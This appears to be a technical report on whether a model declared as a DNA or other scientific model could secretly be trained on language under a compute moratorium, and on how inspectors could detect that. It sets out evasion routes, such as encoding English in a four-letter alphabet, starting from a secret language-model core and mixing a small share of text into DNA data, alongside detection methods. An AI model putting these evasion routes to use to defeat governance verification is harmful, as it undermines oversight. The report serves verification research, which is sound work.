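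Researchers usually compare such models by bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained plain transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters on bytes and on word pieces, using up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as the word-piece models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8, a much better score. The trend suggests that the two would perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

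The gap may close because a larger run can more easily spare the computation a byte model needs to learn what a tokenizer supplies. The trained byte model that Lee and colleagues examined had learned much of this, since its uncertainty was high at the first letter of a typical word piece and fell over the letters after it.

The losses that Limisiewicz and colleagues published are less favourable. If we interpolate between them, a character-level model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP does about as well as a word-piece model trained with an eighth of that compute. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP the ratio is still about six, whereas Lee and colleagues found little more than two. Part of the difference may come from the character model's vocabulary of 148,000 entries, which covers most of the world's scripts. Scoring every entry at every character takes a lot of compute, which a model with 256 symbols avoids.

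In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of four neighbouring bytes for the first 30% of training and had the model predict the next four together, and they added learned vectors for common byte sequences. With these changes, byte models predicted text better than word-piece models of the same size, but still did worse than word-piece models trained with the same amount of computation, at every amount tested. A longer sequence gives the model more steps in which to process the same text, and some of that extra processing improves its predictions. This is one reason why counting symbols alone can overstate the disadvantage of longer sequences.

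Marathe and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, kept the core at 1.28 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion bytes. Some models learned from text alone and others by distillation, imitating the probabilities of a larger model. The word-piece models led at first and then levelled off, while the byte models kept improving. By extrapolation, distilled byte models would reach the word-piece models' ceiling after 6 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That ceiling exists because the models are small. A developer with that much compute would train a larger word-piece model, so reaching the ceiling would not show that bytes are as compute-efficient as word pieces.

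All these figures are for models that predict the next symbol. Lee and colleagues also tested masked diffusion, in which a model learns to fill in hidden symbols in any order, much as ESM3 does with proteins. With masked diffusion, byte models needed 34 times as much computation as word-piece models at 1.2 bits per byte, and the projected break-even point was 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Quadrupling the size of the byte model did not improve its average score on reasoning tests. A masked objective combined with single-letter tokens is therefore better evidence against hidden language training than either is alone, provided the run used the masked objective throughout.

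### Grouping symbols inside the model

Most of the cost comes from running the large core once for every symbol. A developer can avoid this by letting small networks handle the individual symbols and running the core once per group. For a given text,

cost ≈ symbols × cost of the small networks + groups × cost of the core.

A smaller alphabet increases the first term, but the number of groups can stay the same.

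Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) describe in *Byte Latent Transformer*, forms its groups by predictability. A separate model with 100 million parameters estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v, and from these the program calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

A new group starts wherever H rises above a threshold. This tends to happen at the beginning of a word, because the end of a word is easy to guess. A small encoder condenses each group into one vector, the core processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

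The largest version had 8 billion parameters and averaged 61.1% on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, against 60.0% for a word-piece model trained with equal computation, about 5 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. The lead is small, and Pagnoni and colleagues obtained it after lowering the threshold for the tests, which improved the scores but made the model slower to run. Even so, the result is good evidence that reading bytes need not take more computation than reading word pieces.

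Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the separate model. In their design, H-Net, the network compares its internal vector at each position with the one before and starts a new group if they differ enough:

boundary score = ½ (1 − cosine similarity), with a new group at 0.5 or above.

It learns the vectors during training, and so learns the boundaries too. Hwang and colleagues compared several designs on the same English text, using about the same amount of computation for each.

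| Model | Bits per byte | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word-piece transformer, 760 million parameters | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Plain byte transformer | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| H-Net with fixed groups of six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% |
| H-Net with two levels of learned groups | 0.743 | 55.5% |

Even crude, fixed groups recovered most of the lost performance, and learned groups recovered all of it and improved on it. At the next size up, the two-level H-Net scored 58.2%, compared with 55.5% for a word-piece model of 1.3 billion parameters.

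Limisiewicz and colleagues ran a test close to the inspector's question. They doubled the length of English text by inserting a dummy byte after each byte, then trained Byte Latent Transformer models on it with 10²⁰ FLOP. The best group size rose from 3.7 bytes to 7.0, so each group still held about the same amount of English. Prediction was only slightly worse, at 0.984 bits per original byte (0.492 per byte of the doubled text) against 0.960 for normal English. Russian text is also longer in bytes, because computers store each Cyrillic letter as two bytes, and its best group size was 5.7 bytes, again larger than for normal English.

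A dummy byte is much easier to handle than a code that spreads each letter over four symbols, but the formula for computation still gives a rough estimate for such a code. In the largest configuration that Limisiewicz and colleagues describe, with groups of four bytes, the core accounts for 87% of the computation and the small networks for 13%. Four times as many symbols in the same number of groups would raise the total from 100 to 87 + 4 × 13 = 139, an increase of about 40%. By this estimate, a grouped model could learn from four-letter English with about 1.4 times the computation needed for word pieces, instead of 16 times. The estimate assumes that the small networks could learn the code without becoming larger, which these experiments did not test.

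An inspector could see the grouping layers in the training code, but they would not be a sign of fraud. Hwang and colleagues also trained H-Nets on the human genome, where grouping let the models match ordinary designs with 3.6 times less data. They aimed for groups of about three DNA letters. English in a four-letter code would do best with groups of around sixteen letters, if the usual four bytes per group still applied. An inspector would have reason to ask about a declared DNA model with such long groups, though it's too early to say what is normal for DNA.

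### Why DNA models often avoid the standard transformer

Before choosing a design for the first Evo in 2024, its developers ran scaling tests on single DNA letters, and standard transformers did worse than other designs. They chose a design that combines transformer layers with long-convolution layers, which apply a learned filter along the whole sequence instead of comparing every pair of positions. According to *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025), the computation Evo needed grew almost in proportion to sequence length, while a transformer's grew with the square of the length.

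Later results are similar, though the gap is sometimes small. In a small test by Hwang and colleagues on the human genome, a transformer reached a perplexity of 2.769, while a model built from Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence, reached 2.757. Unstable training may explain some of the transformers' trouble. In *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), billion-parameter transformers repeatedly broke down on DNA letters around step 10,000, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate tenfold to finish the runs.

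A core like Evo's is almost no evidence of real DNA work, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hwang and colleagues found that Mamba-2 layers also did better than a plain transformer on English bytes, at 0.845 bits per byte against 0.859. Such layers seem to suit long sequences of small symbols, whatever the symbols stand for, so a developer who trained on re-encoded text would have the same reason to choose them as a genome laboratory would.

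### Text compressed almost to randomness

In theory, the text in the earlier example could fit into fewer than 4,000 symbols. A good language model can predict English well enough to compress it to less than one bit per byte, so the example's 1,000 bytes would fit into 500 symbols from a four-letter alphabet. If a model could learn from text compressed this way, a four-letter alphabet would need only twice as many symbols as word pieces.

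Lester and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, tried to train language models on compressed text because shorter sequences would take less compute to process. They used arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to encode text in nearly the fewest possible bits. Language models could not readily learn from the compressed text. Good compression removes as much regularity as possible, so the output looks almost random. The meaning of each bit also depends on everything before it, so the same word is rarely encoded the same way twice.

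Dividing the text into blocks that each compressed to the same number of bits worked better. Models trained on these blocks predicted text much better than byte-level models, but worse than models of the same size that used word pieces.

This limits what a developer could hide through encoding. If a code leaves English easy to learn, the encoded data keeps the regularities of English, including a predictability far above that of DNA, which would show up in the training loss. Removing those regularities would hide them from the model as well as from an outsider. The blocks fall between these two cases, so the trade-off is not absolute, and Lester and colleagues did not test how easily an outsider could recognise the encoded text as language.

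### Reading text as pictures

A weather model's channels could hold pictures of text, and a model can learn language from such pictures. PIXEL, the model in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), learned English this way. A program draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 wide, which divides into 529 square patches. The program hides some of the patches, and PIXEL learns to reconstruct their pixels. One channel of GraphCast's grid has enough points to hold seven of these strips, at one pixel per point.

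PIXEL did learn some language. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) cites tests that found knowledge of syntax and meaning in such models, and mentions their use on untranscribed historical documents. A model can evidently learn about language while being trained to predict pixel values, which weakens the output head as evidence of what a model learned. But this is an inefficient way to learn language. *Pixology* (2024) reports that pixel models don't outperform comparable word-piece models on most tasks.

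Generating text as pixels is harder for a model than reading it. *PIXAR* (2024) presents a model that generates such text one piece at a time. On two tests of free-form answers, it came closer to GPT-2, then five years old, but remained behind stronger models that work with symbols. The model needed a second training objective to make its generated text clearer.

Two systems appear to do much better. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that recovers more than ten word pieces of text from each vector of image data. *Glyph* (2025) describes a model that reads long documents as page images, using about a third as many tokens as the text would need, and performs as well as text models of similar size. An image channel can therefore deliver text very compactly.

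That doesn't mean it is a good way to learn language. Both systems produce their answers as ordinary text tokens, and they rely on knowledge of language that they may not have learned from images. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much DeepSeek-OCR relies on such knowledge by corrupting words and sentences so that they no longer made sense. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, because the model had been guessing much of the text from context. It also failed completely on documents of around 10,000 text tokens. PIXEL and PIXAR are better guides to how well a model would learn language if it started from random weights and had only image-like inputs and outputs. Their results suggest a heavy penalty, though none of these studies measured it in FLOP.

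### How well is the price known?

Even for bytes, the measurements are less reliable than the ratios suggest, because most of them use bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that some vocabularies get better scores on this measure before a model has learned anything. They also found that bits per byte poorly predicted test performance among models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on a set of maths problems, and the correlation for grammar was practically zero. Marathe and colleagues found a similar mismatch at about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, where their byte models had better bits per byte than the word-piece model trained on text alone but did worse on most tasks. The models may therefore not be equally capable at the point where Lee and colleagues expect bytes to catch up.

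Another problem is that the plain byte comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Limisiewicz and colleagues stop at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 500 times larger. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best group size shrinks as runs grow, which would make small symbols less of a handicap. But their two fitted formulas, one for word-piece models and one for grouped models, give very different best sizes when extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.3 and about 2.6 bytes per token. If the lower figure were right, single bytes would be close to ideal at that scale.

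For alphabets of four or twenty letters, the only estimates come from counting symbols. The byte results show that such estimates can be too high or too low, since counting predicts a fourfold increase and the measured ratios range from 2.3 to 8. The sixteenfold estimate for four letters is no more certain, and grouping letters might remove most of the increase.

The difference matters under the MIRI draft. Suppose a developer got an exemption for a DNA model the size of the larger Evo 2, at 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and trained it on English encoded in a four-letter alphabet. If this encoding takes sixteen times as much compute as word pieces for the same text, the run would process as much text as a word-piece run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval. If it takes 1.4 times as much, the equivalent would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would ban.

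## Can a language-trained model be given scientific inputs and outputs?

A training run on encoded text would use one alphabet throughout. But a developer can also train a model's core on ordinary text and attach scientific input channels and output heads afterwards, since they are such a small part of a large model. Researchers have done this openly for years, mostly to test whether language training helps with other kinds of data.

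### A frozen GPT-2 that reads proteins

The best-known early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is described in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). Lu, Abbeel and colleagues gave the small version of GPT-2 new input and output layers and froze its attention and feedforward layers, which hold nearly all the weights in the core. They trained only the new layers, the vectors that mark each token's position, and some scaling factors. For a task with small photographs, the trained parts made up about 107,000 of the model's 124 million parameters, or 0.086%. In GPT-2 XL the share would be 0.029%.

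In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through the attention layers. The frozen model therefore had to relate the parts of a picture or a protein to each other using attention layers trained on English text.

Lu and colleagues tested frozen GPT-2 on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested lists of operations and recognising handwritten digits. On six of them, it scored within four percentage points of a fully trained transformer or beat it. The seventh task was to assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds from its amino acid sequence. Frozen GPT-2 was correct 12.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a frozen core with random weights and 7.5% for a frozen core trained on photographs. A published transformer trained from scratch had scored 9%.

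The comparison was uneven, though, because several of the fully trained models were smaller and Lu and colleagues used the same learning rate for nearly everything. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from a millionth to a hundredth and found that the original rate was just below the point where full training collapses. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers at its best learning rate.

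| Core | Nested lists | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, trained on language | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from language weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With fair tuning, the frozen cores fall well behind on everything except digits. Language training still helps a frozen core in every column. When all the weights can change, language training clearly helps on the hardest image task and makes little difference elsewhere. Rothermel and colleagues could not easily repeat the protein task because the released code did not support it, so their study did not check the one biological result.

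A developer who starts from a language-trained core and trains all of it on scientific data can therefore expect to lose little or no performance. If that holds for larger models, good results in the declared domain do not show that the core was trained only on data from that domain.

### Does language training help with measurements?

Much of the later argument concerns time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures or electricity use. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three popular forecasting systems that passed this data through GPT-2 or Meta's LLaMA. They made three simpler versions of each system by removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer, or replacing it with a single transformer block. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, a simpler version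 scored best in 26 of 26 comparisons for one system, 22 of 26 for another and 19 of 26 for the third. The simpler versions also cut computing time by up to a factor of a thousand.

Those counts make the language models look a little worse than they are. Each original system was compared with three simpler versions, so if all four had been equally good, a simpler version would still have come out best in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. Even allowing for this, the language model added nothing to the last system and probably made the other two slightly worse. Replacing the language-trained weights with random ones made no difference either.

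Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that such tests used too little data and too few of the language model's layers. They trained forecasters built around a complete GPT-2 on 55 datasets and kept seven others for testing. When training could change GPT-2's weights, starting from language-trained weights beat starting from random ones on 7 of 10 datasets seen in training and 5 of the 7 held-out ones. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, 12 or more wins out of 17 would happen about 7% of the time. When GPT-2's weights were frozen, the language-trained version won on all 17. But frozen random weights are a weak baseline, since removing GPT-2 from that version also improved the forecasts on all 17.

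The clearest benefit so far is faster training. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, into a forecaster. They sorted the measurements into 1,024 bins and assigned the bins to the first 1,024 entries in Qwen's vocabulary. A model of the same design that started from random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. When they froze the core and trained only the input and output layers, the advantage shrank to 2.3 times.

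The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It adds that removing the language model while also changing the encoder or the preprocessing does not isolate the effect of language training, because it compares two different systems. An honest forecasting laboratory could reasonably choose whether or not to start from a language model to save time.

Roger and colleagues also ran ordinary text through the model during its retraining to measure how its language ability changed. They calculated the model's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which its internal values vary. With full training, the effective rank for text fell from about 165 to 25, and the model became much worse at predicting text. A frozen core avoids this loss because none of its weights change. Full training usually works best for science, but it also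 does the most damage to language ability, at least in this one small model. The measurements do not show how much text would be needed to restore that ability.

### A new tokenizer for a finished model

Those experiments moved a core to a different kind of data. Developers can also keep the data and replace the tokenizer, which affects what an inspector can conclude from a vocabulary. The core has adapted to the old embedding rows, so the new tokens need rows it can use.

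Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, did this on a large scale at the Allen Institute for AI. They took Olmo 3 7B, a finished language model that reads word pieces, and converted it into Bolmo 7B, which reads and writes bytes. Bolmo groups bytes inside the model, much as the Byte Latent Transformer does, so its core still runs about once per word piece. The conversion had two stages:

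1. They kept Olmo's core frozen and trained small new layers around it on 9.8 billion tokens of text. The new layers learned to place group boundaries where the old tokenizer had placed them, to send the core nearly the same signals as the old embedding matrix, and to give each word piece the same probability as the old output head.
2. They then trained the whole model, core included, to predict the next byte, on text that the old tokenizer would have cut into 39.3 billion tokens.

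Minixhofer and colleagues put the compute required at less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The usual formula gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

| Average score (%) | Olmo 3 7B, word pieces | Bolmo 7B, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions with free answers | 72.4 | 70.9 |
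| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |

Only performance in mathematics fell much. Minixhofer and colleagues also gave Olmo the same further training without changing its tokenizer, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to that training rather than to the switch to bytes. The large gain in spelling comes partly from practice examples they added to the data.

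A model's final tokenizer therefore need not be the one it had during most of its training. Bolmo's output head has 512 entries, one for each byte value and one for each byte value followed by a group boundary. Evo 2's vocabulary is the same size, but nearly all of the training of Bolmo's core used word pieces.

Bolmo does retain obvious evidence of its origin, because the finished model still contains Olmo's table of word-piece embeddings. For each byte, the model finds the longest word piece that ends there and adds that piece's old embedding row to the byte's vector. An inspector who found such a table in a declared DNA model would know to ask about it. Not finding one would tell the inspector less, since Minixhofer and colleagues say the table isn't strictly necessary.

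Bolmo also remained a language model. Its bytes encode the same English text that the word pieces did, which makes its conversion easier than one from English to DNA. Scientific models that were openly built from language models are better evidence about that larger change.

### Scientific models with a language model inside

The simplest way to use a language model for science is to write the scientific data as text. C2S-Scale, from Yale and Google, represents a cell as a "sentence" that lists the names of its most active genes in order of activity (Google Research, *Teaching machines the language of biology*). Unlike Geneformer, which has a token for each gene, C2S-Scale can use the vocabulary of an ordinary language model. Its largest version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Google's Gemma (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025, *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy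 pathway*).

According to Helical's *Model Card for Cell2Sen (C2S-Scale)*, the training data covers more than 50 million human and mouse cells, plus annotations and scientific literature, and totals over a billion tokens. Training the largest version on a billion tokens once takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is tiny by the standards of the MIRI draft because Google had already done the language training.

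In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Generate Stable Inorganic Materials as Text*, Gruver, Sriram and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's LLaMA-2 further on text descriptions of the atomic structures of crystals. About 90% of the structures it generated obeyed basic physical rules about the positions and charges of atoms. Of the materials generated by the 70-billion-parameter version, 49% were predicted to be stable or nearly stable, compared with 28% for a specialised crystal model. Larger language models also captured the symmetries of crystals better, although their design, unlike UMA's, does not build those symmetries in.

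Some of the newest models have scientific inputs and outputs added to a language-trained core. *面向科学理解与生成，多模态科学基础模型“神珍”上线* (江, 2026) describes MKB, which a Shanghai institute released in July 2026. Its core is Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that handles language and images. The developers added separate pathways for DNA, RNA, proteins, small molecules, weather and medical images. MKB can output text, an RNA sequence or a complete global weather map. It has about 11 billion parameters, so the added parts may account for more than a quarter of the model.

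A model with a language-trained core can thus produce genuine weather output. On 20 DNA, RNA and protein tasks, MKB scored higher than Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with about a trillion parameters, on ten and lower on the other ten. *MatVerse* (2026) lists a newer model in the same series as Intern-S1-Pro, Intern-S2-Preview, in its references as a "scientific agentic foundation model", which suggests it carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

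GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, but researchers can use it much like any other chatbot. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that the model used 31% fewer tokens on genomics work than the general-purpose GPT-5.5, and that plugins connect it to more than 50 scientific databases.

A label such as "scientific language model" does not show what a core was trained on. Alibaba's LOGOS, according to *Alibaba Open-Sources Unified Scientific AI Model* (2026), handles proteins, small molecules and materials as text sequences in one "scientific grammar". That description could fit a model that was first trained on English or one that was never trained on English, so an inspector would have to ask which it is.

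### Should a narrow exemption cover them?

The argument for covering such models is that they are useful. Gruver and colleagues' model beat a specialised crystal model by a wide margin, and researchers can use words to request a material from it. MKB handles six kinds of data with one core, so it would fit poorly under a rule that requires each model to serve a single field. If scientific models keep improving with the size of the language model inside them, a rule that excludes language would exclude some of the best tools for medicine and materials.

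However, a run that includes a large amount of general text produces a general language model, whatever the developer adds later. An exemption that covered such runs would permit what the moratorium is meant to stop. It would also remove most of the evidence in the interface signature. If the declared domain were "biology, including its literature", honest developers would routinely need English word pieces, so a text vocabulary or a trained row for the letter "e" would no longer suggest a violation.

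Scientific models don't always need language training either. Biohub (2026) presents ESMC, which learned from protein sequences, as state of the art. The time-series results also give little reason to think that every scientific field needs a core trained on text.

The case against seems stronger for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because the known examples need so little computation of their own. Under the MIRI draft, developers could still train existing models further with up to 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 600 passes over a billion tokens with the largest C2S-Scale. Scientists could keep adapting existing language models and declare them as such. The drawback would come later, as those models aged and nobody could train a much larger replacement. A government that cared most about drug discovery might reasonably decide that this drawback was too serious, but it would then need another way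 to control what the replacement could do.

### Testing for a shared ancestor

An inspector may want to know whether a declared scientific model started from a particular language model. Comparing the two models' outputs is an unreliable way to find out. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, had predictions that differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did. They developed tests that compare the models' weights instead.

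Their main idea resembles the argument about shuffled token numbers. Each layer of the core contains thousands of units, and their order has no effect on what the model does. If two models start from separate random weights, unit 17 in one doesn't correspond to unit 17 in the other. If one model starts from the other's weights, its units start in the same order, and further training adjusts them without reordering them.

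For two models with layers of the same size, the test works as follows:

1. It compares the incoming weights of every unit in a layer of one model with those of every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It measures how far the pairing agrees with the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (h(h² − 1))

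Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d_i is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. If every unit is in the same position as its partner, r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance, and combines the p-values from all layers.

If an inspector treats p-values below one in a million as proof of shared origin, the test will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a million. This rate follows mathematically, whatever data the models were trained on, provided that at least one of them started from random weights and its training program treated all the units alike.

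Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and the models made from it, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format to represent. Unrelated pairs gave ordinary values such as 0.16 and 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

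A more flexible version of the test doesn't require the layers to be the same size or the units to be in their original order. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any reordering has to move both together. The test pairs units between the two models once for each set of weights, based on how that set responds to the same inputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It worked on all the related pairs, and it still worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of the 32 feedforward layers in a descendant of Llama 2 with a new layer they had trained from scratch.

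Comparing layers one by one also shows which parts two models share. Zhu and colleagues traced the layers of the small Llama 3.2 models to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1. With the weights test, they found parts of Mistral's 7B model in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose hybrid design belongs to the same family as that of the first Evo model. An inspector could therefore find a core borrowed from another model even when the two models' overall designs look different.

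The flexible version has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, though its results for 141 unrelated pairs looked roughly as expected. A separate check on two unrelated OLMo models gave a value of 0.027, which would count as a link at the common threshold of 0.05. Related pairs give much smaller values, so a strict threshold avoids this false alarm while missing almost no real links.

All these models were language models, but the weights test doesn't depend on a tokenizer, so it should also work on a core with scientific inputs and outputs. It would identify a frozen core immediately. It is less certain how well the traces would survive a long training run on scientific data. Llemma's extra training used about a twelfth as many tokens as the run that produced the larger Evo 2.

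Bolmo provides some encouraging evidence. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that had taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions and added them to Bolmo's core without further training. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. This could hardly have worked if converting Olmo 3 into Bolmo had disturbed the core much, though the conversion was short and used only text.

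### The secret ancestor

The tests compare two models, so the inspector needs a candidate ancestor. The inspector can try many public language models, but a company may have language models whose weights it has never released. If a core descends from one of those, every comparison with a public model will correctly show no relation.

Finding no relation between two models also doesn't show what data they were trained on. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they start from separate random weights, even if both learn from the same text or one learns from the other's outputs. A core trained from scratch on English would therefore be independent of every other model.

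A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to match. A match with a public language model nearly proves where the core came from, and it contradicts any declaration that the developer trained only on proteins. Suppose instead that an inspector checks every public language model and finds no match. To use invented numbers, this would happen with all honest protein developers and with the 30% of false declarers who started from a secret model or trained from scratch. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which raises odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the declaration to 30 to 1. If 90% of false declarers would also produce no match, the ratio would be only 1.1.

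One result hints at a way to detect language training without access to the model's ancestor. Roger and colleagues fed a smooth wave to their two kinds of forecaster and looked at the internal values in three layers. Two directions captured 72–73% of the variation in the model that started from random weights, but only 25–41% in the model that started from language. This may be because the second model represented the wave in a more complicated space left over from text. If language training always left such a mark, an inspector could look for it directly. So far the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of data, and the inspector would still need a similar model with no language training for comparison.

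## Which checks make a false declaration harder to sustain?

No single test can settle whether a declaration is true, so an inspector has to decide which tests to run and in what order. It makes sense to start with tests that take little time and expose few secrets, and to move on to slower or more intrusive ones only if real doubt remains.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | What it exposes |
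|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration and tokenizer files | Ordinary text vocabularies | Files that belong to another run, text re-encoded in the declared alphabet | The model's size and general design |
| Examine the weights | Trained rows for undeclared symbols, cores from known language models | Re-encoded text, cores from secret language models | The whole model, if the inspector can copy it |
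| Run the model on fresh data from its declared domain | Models that never learned the domain | Anything else the model learned | How good the model is |
| Watch or rerun part of the training | False code, undeclared data, a false starting point | Data that is itself in disguise | Code, data and training methods |

The first three steps need little computing. Scoring 100 million fresh DNA letters with the larger Evo 2 would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over two hours on one H100 at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. Retraining needs much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that repeating just 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would occupy 16 H100s for a week.

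Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the training code as plausibly the most sensitive part of a declaration because it contains the developer's own discoveries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that some governments might come to guard such code as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

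Harack and colleagues suggest running the inspector's software in a data centre that both sides have checked. The software would examine the model and report only whether it complies. Each side can read the other's code before it runs, and the operators can wipe the computer's memory afterwards. Human inspectors would remember what they saw, so people would see the material only when the automated tests left a question open.

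### Measuring predictability in bits

When an inspector runs a model, the most useful number to calculate is how well it predicts each symbol:

bits per symbol = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(x_t)

N is the number of symbols in the sample, and p(x_t) is the probability that the model gave to the symbol at position t. A model that always gives the right symbol a probability of one half scores 1 bit. Guessing evenly among the four DNA letters scores 2 bits, and guessing evenly among twenty amino acids scores 4.32. Perplexity expresses the same measure as 2 raised to the number of bits. Training programs usually log the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

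| Data | Evidence | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | Specialised compression programs | About 1.9 per base |
| Human DNA | Perplexity of 2.757, from Hwang and colleagues | 1.46 per base |
| Proteins | Perplexity of 10.45 for the smallest ESM-2 and 6.37 for the largest | 3.39 to 2.67 per amino acid |
| English | Language models of various sizes | About 0.75 to 1 per character |

The protein figures are slightly too favorable to the model, because ESM-2 sees the sequence on both sides of the gap it has to fill. Even so, English is highly predictable, proteins are much less so, and bacterial DNA is close to random.

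Re-encoding spreads the unpredictability of a text over more symbols but doesn't add to it. If English takes 1 bit per character and a code uses four DNA letters for each character, a model that has learned the code well needs only 0.25 bits per base. No ordinary genome is nearly that predictable over its whole length. The alphabet of ESM-2, a protein model, can spell English directly, and English written in it should take somewhat over 1 bit per letter, less than half the best figure for proteins.

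A training run that consisted entirely of encoded English would be detectable from its training loss. The developer supplies the loss log, but an inspector can check it by running the finished model on samples of the declared training data.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose instead that 5% of a bacterial DNA collection is English in a four-letter code. The average becomes

0.95 × 1.90 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.82 bits per base.

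Replacing about a fifth of the bacterial DNA with human DNA would cause the same 0.08-bit drop, because human DNA scores 0.44 bits lower. An inspector who looked only at the average could not tell whether the developer had added English text or human DNA.

The spread of scores across samples is much more informative. If the text comes in separate documents, most samples will score around 1.9 and a few around 0.25, with little in between. If 5% of the samples are text, a random draw of 100 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only 1% were text, the inspector would need about 460 samples for a 99% chance. Mixing text and DNA within a sample doesn't help the developer much, because the model gives a probability for every base and the inspector can plot the score along the sequence.

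Five percent of a training run the size of the larger Evo 2 is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If training on text encoded in a four-letter alphabet takes sixteen times as much compute as training on word pieces, using that 5% for encoded text would train a language model about as well as 7 × 10²¹ FLOP spent on ordinary text, an amount the MIRI draft allows without approval. If the encoding takes only 1.4 times as much compute, the equivalent is 8 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval.

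An exemption could reasonably tolerate a small share of foreign data, and it may have to. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their methods to large-scale use of computing. They think it is feasible to verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

### Repetitive DNA and other false alarms

Low scores also occur in real genomes. About half of the human genome consists of repeats, some of which are the same few letters over and over. The ends of human chromosomes repeat TTAGGG hundreds of times, and after a few copies a model can predict the rest almost perfectly. So an inspector who treated every sample below 1 bit as hidden text would accuse many honest laboratories.

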